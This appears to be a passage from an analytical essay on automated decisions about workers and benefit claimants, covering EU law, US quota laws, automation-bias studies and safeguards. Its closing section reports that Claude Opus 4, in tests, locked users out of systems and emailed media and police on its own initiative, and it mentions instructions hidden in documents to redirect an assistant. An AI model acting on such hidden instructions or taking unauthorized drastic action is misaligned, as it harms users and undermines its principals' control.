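The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early draft from the member states that appeared to drop this change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on a negotiating position in October, but the European Parliament still had to agree on its own. The existing article therefore still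 applies. Britain, which kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, passed a law in 2025 that generally allows automated decisions if people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene, with stricter rules for sensitive data.

### What must an institution explain?

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of which of her personal data the company had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested telling her how different data would have changed the result.

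For a driver whom Uber flagged for collecting ten cancellation fees in a weekend, such an explanation might be that six would not have triggered the flag. That would reveal something about the threshold, which an Amsterdam judge allowed Uber to keep secret in 2023. Under the later ruling, a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see and could still keep a fraud threshold secret.

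An explanation helps only if the person can use it. An explanation would tell Petra that the employer flagged her for signing in from a new country, but it wouldn't stop the employer from penalizing her for that.

### Platform workers and high-risk systems

The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) covers people who find work through apps such as Uber. It limits what can go into the baseline by forbidding platforms to collect data about these people while they are not working or offering to work. Platforms also can't process private conversations or infer someone's state of health, so a company could record that a courier has slowed down but couldn't have software infer that she is ill.

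A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. It must also disclose the main parameters its software uses, the weight of each, and how a worker's behavior affects decisions. The right to reasons and review does not cover people who count as "business users" under another EU law, a group that may include some self-employed drivers.

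Only four EU countries met the deadline for putting these rules into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws by December 1, and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) suggests that Lithuania was the fourth. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Workers there still have their GDPR rights, but they generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it becomes national law.

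The AI Act covers more workplaces. It classes software that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk, along with software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Employers that use such a system will have to tell their workers, and people will be able to ask for an explanation of some decisions. Under Article 14, these systems must be designed so that human supervisors can understand them, recognize their own tendency to rely on them too much, and override them. The Act doesn't class software for detecting financial fraud as high-risk credit scoring, so these rules would do little for a customer whose card is blocked for suspected fraud.

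The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as December 2, 2027.

### Quotas and automated decisions in the United States

California requires large warehouse employers to describe each quota in writing, including any penalty for missing it. They can't discipline workers for missing a quota that wasn't disclosed or that prevents them from taking breaks or using the bathroom. A worker who believes a quota has prevented either can request 90 days of their own speed data. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have similar laws. New York's law also lets workers request combined data on colleagues in similar jobs, which makes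 it easier to challenge a baseline based on those colleagues.

In June 2024, California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for not giving workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon argued that it didn't need to give notice because it compared workers with their peers. The commissioner replied that this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent, and Amazon appealed. If peer comparisons fell outside the law, an employer could avoid disclosing a quota by recalculating it every week.

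California's privacy regulator has also written rules for software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions in areas such as employment and lending. Businesses must tell people about the software and, depending on the decision, offer a way to opt out or appeal to a person. The rules don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the result, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision, so having someone click "approve" isn't enough to exempt a business.

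### Do human reviewers correct the software?

Reviewers can be much less independent than these laws assume. Psychologists call the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence **automation bias**. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it in a simulated flight task where participants could always check reliable gauges. When the automated aid failed to mention an event, participants who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, while those without it responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, participants followed it about 65% of the time.

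Professionals can also be swayed by wrong automated suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

In three experiments with 2,854 people in the Netherlands, including 1,345 civil servants, however, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice about teachers than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made them more careful. So people don't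 always defer to software more than to experts, but an employee could still defer too much to both.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about the families, so they could notice when a score didn't make sense. By contrast, when Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into categories, staff changed its choice in only 0.58% of cases. Nobody knows how many of the software's choices were wrong, so some of that agreement may have been justified.

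A second opinion on how suspicious a deviation looks is not a sufficient safeguard. In the earlier example of an employer of 10,000 people, the software flags about 100 innocent employees and four or five who are misusing their access. Even good reviewers, who clear 95% of the innocent employees and confirm 80% of the real cases, would penalize about five innocent people and fewer than four guilty ones. If they cleared only 20% of the innocent employees, they would penalize about 80 innocent people.

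### Procedures that would have helped

An institution can add procedural safeguards without waiting for a new law, but most of them let some misconduct through.

| Safeguard | A failure it would have prevented | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty unless someone broke a written rule | Petra's warning for working on a Sunday from abroad | Harmful behavior that no rule covers goes unpunished |
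| Ask for an explanation before acting | HMRC's suspension of child benefit for eligible families | A guilty person gains time to hide evidence |
| Let people declare a change of circumstances | Petra's two false alarms when she changed projects | Someone planning misconduct can declare a false reason |
| Delete old data | Robodebt's demands for payslips from years earlier | Slow or old misconduct becomes harder to find |
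| Randomly check people whom the system did not flag | An employer's belief that a system works because it raises few alerts | Little missed misconduct, but more work and intrusion |

The written-rule requirement probably limits enforcement less than it seems to. An employer can still investigate a deviation that no rule covers, and a general rule such as "use company records only for your work" covers most data theft, including methods nobody foresaw. Applying the requirement would also have prevented many of Robodebt's 10% penalties.

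The faster harm happens, the more of it can occur while an organization asks about a deviation before acting. HMRC now waits one month before suspending child benefit, which costs about £195 if a family with two children turns out to be ineligible. Waiting that long for all 9,010 families it found ineligible would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the £60 million it says it saved. In return, about 14,000 families it later cleared would have kept their payments during the checks.

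A month is far too long to wait when someone may be stealing files. An employer can instead pause the transfer and phone the employee on a known number, since a thief who has the password could answer a message sent to the account. Asking people to explain also fails to protect them if silence counts as proof, as it did under Robodebt.

Asking workers for an explanation only after deactivating their accounts leaves innocent workers without income in the meantime. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported, but they suggest that reviews often find mistakes.

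Declaring a change works best if someone else can confirm it. Petra's manager could approve her new project, and the software could then compare her with people already working on it. She should be able to declare new working hours without explaining that she is pregnant or caring for a parent. The employer shouldn't penalize her for forgetting to declare a harmless change, because that would turn the safeguard into another requirement to follow her usual pattern.

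In a companion case to the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU held that credit agencies couldn't keep records of people being released from their remaining debts for longer than Germany's public insolvency register did. The register deleted these records after six months, but the agencies kept them for three years. The court reasoned that the release was supposed to let people return to economic life. An employer could similarly stop an old warning from raising someone's risk score after a fixed period. But deleting the logs quickly would make gradual misuse harder to detect. If someone opens one more file each day than the day before, 60 days of records show a rise of about 60 files a day, while 14 days show a rise of only about 14.

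Random checks can show how often a system misses misconduct, but only if the misconduct is fairly common. If 5% of benefit claims contain an error, checking 500 at random should find about 25 and estimate the rate to within about two percentage points. But if only five of 10,000 employees are misusing their access, 500 checks will probably find nobody. Finding none in *n* random checks shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For 500 checks, that is 0.6%, or 60 of the 10,000 employees. The employer would learn more by running simulated attacks, as Google did with Facade, and by randomly checking some of its dismissed alerts.

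### What should an AI assistant do?

An AI assistant that works with Petra every day could notice a deviation before a security analyst does. It might see her send files to a new address, or see a colleague in a shared project download far more than usual. It could stay silent, ask about the activity, report it or block it.

| Response | Evidence the assistant should have | Example |
|---|---|---|
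| Stay silent | Only a harmless departure from habit | Petra works on a Sunday |
| Ask | An unusual request that could do real harm or would be hard to undo | Petra tells it to send forty contracts to an unknown address |
| Report | Specific evidence of a broken rule, and permission to use a reporting channel | An order above €5,000 carries a forged second signature |
| Block | Strong evidence of serious, imminent harm, authority to intervene, and a quick way to reverse the block | Someone using Petra's account starts deleting the company's backups |

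When a user makes an unusual request, the best response is usually to ask them about it. The request may not come from Petra, because someone may have stolen her password or hidden instructions for the assistant in a document. If the assistant suspects this, it should check with Petra through a separate channel. It can also decline its own part of a task, which requires less evidence than locking Petra out of her account.

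The difference between asking a user about a deviation and reporting it can be large. Suppose there is a 4% chance that an unusual transfer is theft, which would cost the company €10,000. Asking takes €2 worth of an innocent user's time and prevents 10% of the loss, since a thief can lie. Reporting prevents 80% of the loss but does €2,000 worth of harm to an innocent user through stress and damage to their reputation. On average, asking gains about €38 and reporting loses €1,600. With these invented figures, reporting is better than asking only if the chance of theft is above about 22%.

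The user's answer also provides evidence. If 90% of innocent users can give an explanation that the assistant can check, but only 20% of thieves can, failing to give one multiplies the odds of theft by eight. The chance of theft rises from 4% to 25%, just enough to justify a report. But the user is still probably innocent, so whoever receives the report should treat it as a clue.

Anthropic and OpenAI both discourage their models from whistleblowing on their own initiative. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing to outsiders, at least for now. Anthropic's reasons include that Claude's judgment may not be good enough and that mistakes could do serious harm. Claude can instead raise concerns in the conversation, ask for further authorization or decline to take part. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) similarly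 tells models not to make enforcing laws or morality a goal of their own, and gives whistleblowing as an example.

These guidelines responded to a risk that has appeared in tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4, now an old model, sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the media and police when it found apparent serious wrongdoing and had been told to act boldly. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information, and logs of unusual behavior are nearly always incomplete.

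An employer can still authorize an assistant to report specific things, such as a missing second signature, but should tell staff about this. Otherwise people may avoid asking the assistant for help with anything unusual. An assistant should be even more cautious about reporting a colleague who isn't its user, because it sees only part of that person's work and may have no way to ask them about it. If Petra's assistant tells her that a colleague has been downloading a lot of files, it has started a rumor without evidence that the colleague broke a rule.
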